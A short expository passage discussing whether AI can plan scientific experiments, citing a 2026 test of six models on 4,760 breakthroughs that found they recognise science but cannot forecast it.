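Amodei also expects AI to choose experiments better. To plan several steps ahead, it would have to predict the results of the earlier steps. In 2026, researchers tested six leading models on 4,760 real breakthroughs, with strict limits on how recent the models' knowledge could be. They concluded that the models could recognise science but not forecast it.

Forecasting a breakthrough is harder than predicting the result of one planned experiment, because the forecaster has no list of possible answers to choose from. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against AI's ability to skip many links in the chain at once than against its ability to prepare for the likely outcomes of the next experiment.
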